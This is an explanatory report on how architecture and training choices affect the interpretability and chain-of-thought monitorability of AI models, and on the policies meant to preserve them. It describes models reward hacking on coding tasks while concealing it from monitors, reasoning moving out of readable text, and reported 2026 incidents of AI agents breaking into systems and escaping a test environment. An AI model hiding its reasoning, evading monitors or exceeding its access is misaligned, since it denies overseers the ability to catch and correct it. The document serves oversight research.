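Before reinforcement learning, a model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. A bigger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning outside the text. OpenAI tested whether this makes bigger models harder to monitor. It pretrained a series of models, using about a hundred times as much computing power for the largest as for the smallest. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks and ran each with several amounts of thinking.

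In this experiment, small models that thought for longer were easier to monitor than large ones that thought briefly. A developer who switches to such a small model gives up a little ability and pays more to run it. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". They are an interpretability cost as this report uses the term, though a developer can wait until after training to decide whether to accept them.

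The size of the tax is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the pattern. The company also measured ability on subjects it had used in training, and a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. It did not count the extra time users would wait, which could matter commercially as much as the computing cost.

Increasing model size has therefore reduced monitorability more clearly than ordinary reinforcement learning has. A team that always moves to the largest model it can afford, and limits the model's thinking to save time, will tend to lose monitorability even if its training doesn't penalise readable reasoning.

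### Rewards for the reasoning itself

Developers can also reward or penalise the chain of thought directly. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can make the reasoning less informative.

Not every reward on the text has this effect. It matters whether the text that earns the reward can still describe the work needed for a correct answer. A model that can explain a calculation in a mixture of Chinese and English can also explain it in English, so DeepSeek's language reward still allows an accurate account. A severe length penalty may prevent one, since a model allowed only 50 words for a puzzle with 500 interdependent steps has to abbreviate heavily or leave steps out. Rewarding each correct step should do less harm, because correct steps also lead to correct answers, but only if the steps are scored accurately.

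Training only on outcomes seems to preserve the parts of the text that the answer depends on. A model that needs written steps to solve a problem keeps writing them, and early in training it often writes more. This training does not directly protect features the answer does not depend on, such as consistent language or an admission that a hint influenced the result. An overseer may need that kind of information, for instance to learn that a model suspected it was being tested.

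## When has interpretability survived improvement?

Researchers have made some designs more accurate while keeping them readable, and one change that developers adopted purely for performance gave people more to read. These cases count against the argument's fourth premise, that useful changes tend to reduce interpretability. How much they count against it depends on why interpretability survived.

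### Additive models with pairwise terms

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ).

Here β₀ is a constant and fᵢ(xᵢ) is the height of the curve for input i. The model turns the score into a prediction, such as a patient's chance of dying. The curves can have almost any shape, so the model is more flexible than a weighted sum, but a person can still see how age affects the score by looking at the curve for age.

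An additive model is inaccurate when one input changes the effect of another. Suppose cancer adds 1.0 to the risk score of a 40-year-old but only 0.4 to that of an 80-year-old. An additive model has to add the same amount at every age, so it might add 0.7 and be wrong about both patients. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) noted that additive models were significantly less accurate than models that allow interactions. The paper added a small number of terms that each depend on two inputs. Here, a term for age and cancer would add 0.3 at age 40 and subtract 0.3 at age 80. People can view such a term as a heat map, with one input along each side and colour showing the amount added.

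The program chooses pairs of features through a small version of the development loop. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes it as fitting the single curves first, then adding pairs one at a time, each time picking the pair that most reduces the remaining error. Interpretability is not a criterion, but every change the program can make adds another plot, so the plots still account for the whole prediction, unlike the concepts in a bottleneck with a side channel.

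In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues used the method to predict deaths from pneumonia and hospital readmissions within 30 days. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) credits them with showing that, when a problem has a moderate number of meaningful inputs, these models perform competitively with neural networks and with random forests, which combine many decision trees. The pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as less likely to die was one of these models. Its high accuracy on test cases gave no sign of the mistake, but anyone who looked at the asthma term could easily see it.

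Each added pair makes the model harder to understand as a whole. In a plain additive model, one curve shows age's entire effect on the prediction. If the model also pairs age with six other inputs, a reader has to combine that curve with six heat maps. The FICO credit data, with its 23 inputs, allows 253 pairs and 1,771 groups of three, so developers usually include only some of the pairs and no larger groups. *BAM* (2026) warns that even then, the pairwise terms can have such complicated shapes that people find the model hard to interpret intuitively. Its design restricts each pairwise term to an ellipse, whose position and shape people can read from the model's parameters.

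Each added term has therefore made the model a little less interpretable, but developers can see the decline and decide when to stop. Researchers have kept modifying the design for more than a decade, longer than in any of the other cases. Its record of staying interpretable is partly a matter of definition, though. If someone added an unrestricted neural network to the sum, nobody would call the result an additive model, so it wouldn't count as a failure of the design.

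### Architecture searches that score interpretability

The search for models of genetic sequences that rewarded agreement with expert knowledge was the work of Zhang, Gou and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Architecture Search for Joint Optimization of Predictive Power and Biological Knowledge*. Their networks had to recognise stretches of DNA to which a certain protein binds. Such stretches contain a motif, a short pattern of DNA letters. The first layer of each network consists of filters, small detectors that slide along the sequence, and people can convert a filter's weights into a pattern of letters and compare it with the known motif. The search maximised

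−(prediction loss + λ × distance between the known motif and the closest filter).

The researchers tested this on 20,000 simulated sequences, half of which contained the motif. They trained each of 216 architectures 20 times to measure its accuracy and interpretability, then ran the search with different values of λ. Accuracy remained good at every value up to 1, but the search selected less interpretable models at 0.001 and 0.01. Only 0.1 and 1 gave good results on both measures.

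Models could score well on a measure like this without becoming clearer in any other way. To check, Zhang and colleagues simulated sequences with three motifs and gave the search information about only two. The resulting models also had filters closer to the third motif than other models with the same loss did, whichever motif the researchers withheld. In one comparison of three models with nearly equal loss, one had learned a motif very similar to the true one, and another had learned nothing recognisable.

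This is good evidence that a search can find more readable models without losing accuracy, at least where experts know part of the answer. Most of the evidence comes from simulated data, in which short motifs fully determine the correct labels. The team also searched more than a million architectures using real data on proteins that bind to RNA. Both the loss and the distance from known motifs fell during the search, but the paper doesn't compare this search with a search for accuracy alone.

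Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021) made that comparison for image networks in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*. As a stand-in for interpretability, they used a measure they called introspectability, which needs no expert knowledge. It measures how much the network's average activations differ between categories, such as "cat" and "truck". The table compares searches for accuracy alone with searches for both accuracy and introspectability.

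| Images | Search scored | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Median introspectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 99.1% | 98.8% | 0.255 |
| Handwritten digits | Both | 99.1% | 98.6% | 0.258 |
| Photographs, 10 categories | Accuracy | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.077 |
| Photographs, 10 categories | Both | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.196 |
| Photographs, 120 categories | Accuracy | 47.8% | 44.9% | 0.053 |
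| Photographs, 120 categories | Both | 47.3% | 39.1% | 0.104 |

When Carmichael and colleagues scored networks on both accuracy and introspectability during a search, the best accuracy hardly changed, and on photographs the median introspectability roughly doubled or more than doubled. But the most accurate network in a search was not the most introspectable one. Accurate networks tended to have more convolutional layers, while introspectable ones had more pooling layers, which average neighbouring values. The conflict grew as the task became harder. Carmichael and colleagues remarked that this seems to contradict Rudin, who denies that accuracy and interpretability have to conflict. However, Rudin compares different types of model, while Carmichael and colleagues compared networks of a single type.

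Introspectability has some practical value. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the images, networks with high scores were better at picking out the wrong labels. But distinct activations aren't necessarily understandable to people. Carmichael and colleagues also pointed out that someone could inflate the score by adding useless blocks that the network bypasses.

### Chain of thought as an accidental gain

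People adopted chain of thought because it improved performance, not to help overseers. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* recounts that in late 2020, anonymous 4chan users noticed that GPT-3 could suddenly solve maths problems if they asked it to show its work before answering. Researchers studied the technique under the name "scratchpad" in 2021 and "chain of thought" in 2022, and developers later trained their models to reason this way by default.

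Before that, developers had mostly made language models more capable by making them larger, and in Andresen's view each generation was harder to understand than the last. Longer reasoning also made models more capable, and it happened to produce text that people could read. Andresen describes a study by Baker and colleagues (2025) that tested how much this text helps to catch a model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks. A monitor given only the code caught about 60% of the most common forms of cheating, while one also given the chain of thought caught 95%.

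This is the clearest counterexample to the fourth premise, because developers selected for performance and got more interpretability without selecting for it. In the selection formula, r was positive for this change. But the transformer wasn't originally an interpretable design, so the case doesn't show that such a design can stay interpretable through years of modification. The neurons and weights were also no easier to understand than before, though people gained a readable record of some of the steps between the question and the answer.

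The gain depended on an architecture that has to write out long reasoning as text, and the gain has already begun to shrink as newer models do more reasoning without writing it out.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues built a readable structure into weight-sparse transformers from the start. After every training step, the program set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero, keeping fewer and fewer during the first half of training. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that still did the task well when they froze everything else at its average value.

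The circuit for closing quoted text has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the place where the quotation must close. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they probably have other functions too. Deleting a task's circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that task, which suggests that the model used the circuit.

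Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Understanding this let the researchers predict a mistake they hadn't yet seen. A long list would dilute the average, so the model should close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

The team developed these models largely by trial and error, but it judged changes by circuit size as well as by loss. It found a bug that made some parts of the network become sparse too abruptly, but left the bug in because fixing it made the models very slightly worse on both measures. Another change gave the model a large table of how often one token follows another. This improved the loss, and people can read the table even though it bypasses the rest of the network. Training on more text usually lowered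 the loss but made the circuits larger, so a team that watched only the loss would have trained for longer and lost some interpretability.

#### Cost and scale

These models need so much extra computing power partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other work. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered, so the chip can't make good use of its fastest circuits. Gao and colleagues think that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap completely.

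Because of superposition, an interpretable layer may also need many more neurons than an ordinary one to handle the same number of features. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites theoretical results suggesting that an ordinary layer of width d can compute with up to about d² features. A layer with a thousand neurons could then handle up to about a million features, while a design with one feature per neuron would need a million neurons.

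The approach has therefore not scaled beyond small models, and Gao and colleagues don't expect to train a frontier model this way. They hope to build a series of readable models up to about GPT-3's ability and use them to learn what to look for in ordinary models. One of the researchers wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a special model is a downside, which they accept because the circuits are so clean.

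#### Are the circuits real?

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the main experiment on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by less.

Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had never learned such a rule, but the search found a circuit with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. A real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 parts. In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time in sentences about two people of the same gender, but many of the extracted circuits relied on a shortcut that the model wasn't using and got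 these sentences wrong almost every time.

Drori blames the method for extracting circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori set the deleted parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori had switched to zeros early on because they gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful to the model. The development process selected for interpretability but still went wrong, because it used small circuits as a stand-in for true explanations.

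A second follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of circuits. The researchers set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. By their strictest standard, they could explain 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The benefit of sparse training therefore doesn't depend on how researchers extract circuits, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short explanation.

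#### Sparse activations

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the activations instead of the weights. Each layer of the paper's small model has 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 strongest can be active for any one token. The rule sets the rest to exactly zero, whereas SoLU only shrank weak activations, so LayerNorm could restore them.

To test a neuron, a language model read the passages that activated it most strongly and described what they had in common. It then used the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss, where chance would give 50%. An ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one reached 66.7%, so most of the benefit came from sparsity.

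The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary model to reach the same loss. Across the 35 models that the team trained, the loss was roughly proportional to

M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the width of the layers and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. That is a modest price compared with the cost of sparse weights. Korznikov and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts models already widen their layers by much more without a matching rise in computation. But their model has only five layers and learned from short children's stories, and nobody knows whether the price stays low for a model that has to learn far more.

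### Are ordinary networks already the readable option?

The 2023 post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues against looking for systems that are easier to interpret than neural networks, which are large grids of numbers, or matrices, that critics often call inscrutable. According to the post, any generally intelligent system probably has to consist of many simple connected units, since evolution and decades of AI research succeeded only that way. Among such systems, matrix-based networks are relatively convenient to study because all their units update in step, and researchers can copy them and read every weight. Brain-like networks whose units fire at different times would be harder to follow, and in a network built from physical artificial neurons, even measuring a connection could be a huge task.

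The post also attributes most of the difficulty to what the networks learn. Text covers everything people write about, so any system that predicted it as well as GPT-4 would be complicated inside, whatever its design.

One commenter objected that interpreting a network means translating it into a clearer program, and that if such a program exists, people could in principle write it directly. The author answered that a program can exist and still be nearly impossible to find. For example, researchers can convert many neural networks into equivalent decision trees, but the trees may be enormous, and no method for growing trees would have found them. Another commenter, who had studied the brain, thought brains were easier to understand in one respect, because their specialised regions do the same job in the same place from person to person.

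The argument makes it less likely that developers overlooked a readable alternative as capable as today's networks, but it is weaker as a claim about design choices within neural networks. Korznikov and colleagues compared models that had learned from the same stories and predicted them equally well, and the sparse model's neurons were much easier to describe. Because the models learned from the same stories, the subject matter can't explain that difference. Ordinary networks may therefore be harder to study than they need to be, even if they are easier to study than brains.

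### Designs that match the problem

A more hopeful argument starts from the fact that some restrictions, such as convolution, improve performance because they match the structure of a problem. If developers discovered more of that structure and built it into a model, people would also know what that part of the model was doing. Developers would adopt such a design even if they didn't care about safety, because it would perform best.

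Pairwise terms work this way when the outcome depends on a few pairs of inputs. But even when a model's form matches the problem perfectly, selecting for performance won't necessarily lead to the readable version. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated DNA, the correct answer depended only on one known motif. The search favoured filters 14 letters wide when it put almost all the weight on accuracy, and 20 letters wide when it put most of the weight on agreement with the motif, probably because a wide filter has room for the complete motif. A network can predict well from pieces of a pattern, even when a person would find the whole pattern easier to recognise.

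Nobody knows what the right structure is for language. Studying interpretable models might reveal some of it, but one of the researchers who built the weight-sparse models doubted that even fully understanding a GPT model would make new ones much more efficient. He or she expected the same effort to achieve more in ordinary performance research. If that is right, developers under competitive pressure will seldom find the interpretable design first.

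### What the surviving cases share

In all of these cases except the chain of thought, interpretability survived because researchers made it a criterion for choosing changes. With additive models, they allowed only changes that people could plot. In the architecture searches and the weight-sparse models, they measured interpretability alongside performance. This fits the weak form of the argument, which predicts a loss of interpretability only when nobody guards against it.

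The chain of thought survived for a different reason. The models needed it to solve hard problems, so even a company that doesn't care about interpretability has a reason to keep it until another method works as well. A measurement of interpretability can still be used after such a change, but it protects only the property it measures, as the circuits for Drori's absurd task showed.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary layer to imitate one of their sparse layers. Each neuron in the copy combined the roles of about 150 neurons from the original, which made the copy harder to interpret. Developers routinely make compressed copies of this kind to save money, and comparing the two models' outputs would not reveal the loss of interpretability.

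## What could keep a design interpretable during development?

A safeguard can change how a development team chooses modifications, how it compares them with the baseline, or what happens to a company that adopts a less readable design.

### Measuring interpretability with every change

The most direct remedy is for developers to measure interpretability alongside performance when they compare designs, as some architecture searches do, and to reject any change that lowers interpretability too far.

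A limit on lost interpretability needs a fixed reference point. Suppose a team accepts any change that reduces the design's current interpretability by at most 2%. Twenty such changes could leave it with 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of its original interpretability, even though each change was within the limit. The team can avoid this by setting the limit relative to the original design. Once the design reaches that limit, the team must reject any change that reduces interpretability further, or first find a way to regain some.

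Measuring interpretability also takes time. The people who rated SoLU's neurons spent a minute or two on each. If a change reduced the share of interpretable neurons from 60% to 58%, raters would need to judge about 4,600 neurons in each version to distinguish the drop from chance at the usual 5% level. At 90 seconds a neuron, that would take about 115 hours per version. Karpathy's coding agent kept 20 changes in two days, and rating just those would take about 2,300 hours, so a team working at that speed needs an automatic measure.

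For models that reason in text, Korbak and colleagues suggest metrics such as another language model's rating of how clear the chain of thought is or the share of staged misbehaviour that a monitor catches.

Nobody knows how high such a score has to be, and the right minimum depends on how people will use the model. A monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful if the model can easily try again. A monitor may also be accurate in ordinary tests but fail when the model, or a person misusing it, is trying to avoid detection.

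### Improving the measure instead of the model

A team that selects for a measure also selects for anything else that raises it. For example, a clarity rating goes up if a model writes more clearly, but also if it leaves out steps that are hard to explain.

Suppose a company compares two ways of training a model by how often a monitor finds cheating in the chain of thought. Under the first, the model cheats on 10% of tasks and mentions it nine times out of ten, so the monitor flags 9% of tasks. Under the second, the model cheats on 12% of tasks but mentions it only a quarter of the time, so the monitor flags 3%. The company chooses the second method because the monitor flags fewer tasks, and gets a model that cheats more and is harder to monitor.

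The company's measure might not be safe, even though neither model was trained to satisfy the monitor. Korbak and colleagues warn of a related problem when developers use monitoring to find and fix the flaws that let models cheat in training. The fixes remove the kinds of cheating that models write about, so over several training runs they could favour models whose cheating doesn't show in the text.

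A team can keep an interpretability measure reliable for longer by leaving it out of the training reward and using it only to accept or reject changes to the model. Choosing between two finished models puts much less optimization pressure on the measure than rewarding the model for it at every training step.

A team can also hold back some tests, as Zhang and colleagues did with one of their DNA motifs. For concept bottlenecks, the team could select models by how well they respond to corrections, then test them with another photo's concepts. But if the team revises its models every time they fail the second test, it is selecting for that test too and will eventually need a new one.

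### Predicting what an extension will do

Under a proposal for "inherently interpretable architectures", researchers apply the safeguard earlier, when they choose a change. They start with a small system that they definitely understand. Before extending it, they predict what the larger system will learn and how quickly, given its training data, objective and training time. They then train the larger system and check the prediction. If it fails, they return to theory before extending the system again.

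Researchers never build on an extension they can't explain, which limits how far the system can get ahead of their understanding. The proposal also recommends smaller steps as a system approaches human ability.

The system would have separate modules for separate functions, and would compute in a form people can read directly, such as a graph. The proposal avoids relying on a second AI to translate the computation, since the translation could be misleading. If the computation happens in the graph, any plan to deceive people should be visible there. The proposal's supporters' best guess is that the system should combine neural networks with explicit symbols, because researchers could then more easily follow the effects of changing one module.

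This rule might have helped with SoLU. The team would have had to predict how the extra LayerNorm would affect the neurons before adopting it. The algebra fits on one line, so they might have realised in advance that weak features could get through, though they would still have needed another way to recover the lost performance.

The main drawback of requiring predictions is that it slows development. If each prediction took a week, predictions for 20 extensions would take almost five months. A team could save time by finding promising changes through trial and error and requiring predictions only for those it wants to keep. It would have to make each prediction before looking inside the new model.

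Predictions can also be too easy. The proposal leaves the standard for success negotiable, so a team in a hurry could settle for vague predictions or predict the wrong thing. For example, developers can often forecast a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones without knowing what any of its neurons will represent. A useful prediction has to concern the part of the model that people are supposed to understand, as Gao and colleagues' prediction about nested lists did.

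The proposal's supporters acknowledge that a system that reasons in human language might lack the flexibility to perform well or the precision to express its own steps accurately.

### Norms among developers

In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues ask developers of the most advanced models to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models), and take the scores into account when deciding what to train and release. The paper has authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as well as universities, nonprofits and the UK government.

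The paper gives examples of how the scores could affect development. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to a copy of the model saved before the fall, losing what it has learned since. A developer considering an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought might decide against it. If the developer used that architecture anyway and released the model, it would explain the decision in the system card.

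In another example, rewarding a model for good reasoning steps might make it behave much better but slightly reduce monitorability, and the developer might reasonably accept that loss. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could hinder more effective safety methods. They take no position on showing chains of thought to users. Users could report problems, but companies might then feel pressure to train models to write reasoning that looks harmless.

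The authors wrote as individuals, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, gave similar advice in its *Issue Brief* (2026): "All else equal, prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning". CoTs are chains of thought, and serial reasoning means steps that have to happen in order. The advice applies until interpretability methods "can provide similar levels of insight".

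Taken literally, "all else equal" covers only designs that differ in monitorability alone. Developers rarely face that choice, because they consider latent reasoning only when they expect it to make a model better or cheaper. The brief goes a little further and says developers might turn down a change that would slightly increase capability but make the chain of thought much harder to read.

The brief recommends treating monitorability as "a key safety feature", which leaves the difficult cases open. Suppose a new architecture raises a benchmark score by 5 points but lowers a monitorability score by 0.1. A company that considers that loss equivalent to losing 2 benchmark points would adopt the architecture, but one that considers it equivalent to losing 10 wouldn't. Both could say they followed the recommendation. The Frontier Model Forum also says that other considerations may override several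 of its recommendations.

The advice is unclear about partial changes too. A developer whose model runs its layers twice could claim to have followed it, because the model still needs text for long reasoning. In the dispute over Astra's reported looping, OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). A commitment like that is hard to check unless the company says how much interpretability it would give up, and for what.

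### Why one company's restraint may not last

Even a company that wants to keep its models readable may worry about losing customers to one that doesn't. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a coordination problem because everyone might be better off if all developers kept monitorable designs, but each might abandon them for fear of being outcompeted.

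In an example with invented numbers, companies A and B share a market worth 10 units every six months. If they use the same kind of design, each gets 5. If only one switches to latent reasoning, its product becomes cheaper to run, so it gets 7 and the other gets 3. Each switch also makes a serious accident more likely, which costs each company 1 unit on average.

| | B keeps written reasoning | B switches |
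|---|---|---|
| **A keeps written reasoning** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| **A switches** | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B keeps written reasoning, A gets 6 by switching and 5 by not switching. If B switches, A gets 3 by switching and 2 by not switching. A therefore does better by switching whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both switch and get 3 each, although each would have got 5 if neither had switched.

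The result depends on how much business a company gains by switching. If switching alone won only 0.5 units from the other company, A would get 4.5 after losses from accidents, which is less than 5, so neither company would have a reason to switch. Delaney and colleagues similarly argue that voluntary agreements may be enough when the monitorability tax is small compared with the benefits to society, but that governments may need to pass laws or negotiate international agreements when it is large.

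In the example, a penalty of 2 units for switching would be enough to make both companies keep written reasoning. An agreement could also work if each company promised to keep written reasoning only as long as the other did. Over two years, a company that kept its promise would get 20 units. One that switched secretly would get 15 if the other found out and switched after six months, 18 if that took a year, and 21 if it took 18 months. The agreement therefore works only if each company can quickly find out what the other is doing, which is why Delaney and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to verify compliance before they need them.

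Real markets have more than two companies, and some customers may pay extra for a model they can check. A company might also keep written reasoning because it expects to be blamed for accidents. These factors could make it easier or harder for companies to keep an interpretable design, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they would gain by switching to a less interpretable one.

### Reporting to outsiders

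Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would make the companies' choices visible but leave the decisions to them. Redwood published it on 10 September, just over a week after the news about Astra.

Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, and outside evaluators would verify the figures. Redwood suggests giving each depth as a multiple of the depth of an openly available model, calculated the same way, so that outsiders could work out the approximate depth. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 did not allow this. The evaluators wouldn't need to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to alert them to false figures.

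The reports would cover any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that the company uses only for research. A company loses less by abandoning a prototype than a finished product, so covering prototypes would reveal the information while it can still affect the design.

Companies would also share evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts examine the full results and run their own experiments. Each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one is acceptable, and how it would weigh performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants companies to disclose roughly how much they are investing in such architectures, for example as a share of their research computing power.

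A published policy would settle the question that "all else equal" leaves open, at least for one company. But the company could publish a policy that puts performance first, and the proposal has no penalty for that. The proposal relies on other researchers, customers and governments to react.

Redwood Research notes that AI agents could share parts of their internal working memory in ways that are hard to monitor but barely increase the depth figure, so it asks companies to describe how their agents communicate as well. Companies could also report whether a new method improves a model's performance without a chain of thought by more than the model's general improvement would predict.

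The main drawback for companies is that they would have to reveal some intellectual property. A company that has found a more efficient architecture may not want competitors to know even roughly how deep it is. Redwood thinks the public interest in these decisions is strong enough to justify the disclosure.

### What the law asks for

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. They begin with incidents from 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and another in which Google's Gemini escaped from an outside company's testing environment and hacked several businesses.

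Applied strictly during development, their principle would rule out any change that reduced scrutiny, however much it improved performance. That would settle the cases the Frontier Model Forum leaves open, but it would also block many ordinary improvements, including some increases in model size. A workable law would probably have to allow some loss of scrutiny and specify how to measure it, and companies would then have a strong incentive to do well on that measure.

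Existing laws mostly require companies to report information. US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026). That evidence could include an agent's written reasoning, as it did in the Hugging Face case.

The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the code to send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model. The report has to include:

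- a general description of the architecture and how it differs from those of the company's other models
- information about changes that affect risk, such as a new architecture that greatly improves efficiency, or a chain of thought that is "less legible by humans"
- a general description of the techniques the company plans to use to develop the model over the next six months.

Constantin points out that the position paper requested reports on monitorability, and the code requires companies to file them with a regulator. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also requires companies to keep a detailed description of the architecture, provide it on request, and give independent evaluators access to chains of thought where these exist. Companies need to publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce risk.

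The code does not set a minimum level of readability. Companies promise to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. However, they must allow for their safeguards becoming less effective, so a company that relies on monitoring can't ignore a decline in monitorability. Most of the reporting also comes after the company has finished the model, when it has the most to lose by changing it.

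Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that a gap remains, because companies don't have to disclose their safety judgements as decisions, such as what they count as safe or when they stop testing. The code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to record key decisions for the AI Office. But companies don't have to sign it, and outsiders never see the records, so they can't easily compare them.

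Some companies' safety policies also have "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider releasing an unsafe model if competitors have already done so. In the payoff table, this is A switching because B has switched. In July, the AI Office told signatories that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate evidence and procedures (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

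### When a less readable design might be acceptable

All these safeguards aim to preserve readability, which people value for what it lets them learn about a model. If after-the-fact methods could reveal as much about a model that reasons in vectors, a company could adopt the more efficient design without making its models harder to oversee. The Frontier Model Forum says such methods might one day reveal more than a chain of thought does. A model can leave a motive out of its text, but any motive that affects its behavior must be present somewhere in its activations.

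Some uses may not require people to understand the model's reasoning. If a model writes a mathematical proof that a separate program can check, people can trust the proof without knowing how the model found it. The work of an agent with access to a company's computer systems is harder to check, because the agent might do something harmful on the way to a correct result.

A developer could test whether the new methods are good enough by training a readable model and a less readable one with similar abilities, and giving both the same hidden faults. One team would look for the faults using the chain of thought, and another using the activations. The teams shouldn't know the faults in advance, just as investigators of a real incident wouldn't. The developer would also need to run this test on the new architecture, because methods that work on ordinary transformers may fail there.

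Delaney and colleagues recommend that outside researchers start developing methods now for monitoring and controlling the next generation of architectures, in case developers abandon the current ones. This is a useful precaution, though it could also give companies an excuse to switch before the methods are ready.

The Frontier Model Forum's standard of "similar levels of insight" could become easier to meet if chains of thought become less informative, because after-the-fact methods could then match them without improving. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. Developers could keep the standard from weakening by setting it in advance, for example by requiring after-the-fact methods to catch as much misbehaviour as monitors caught by reading the chains of thought of 2025 models.
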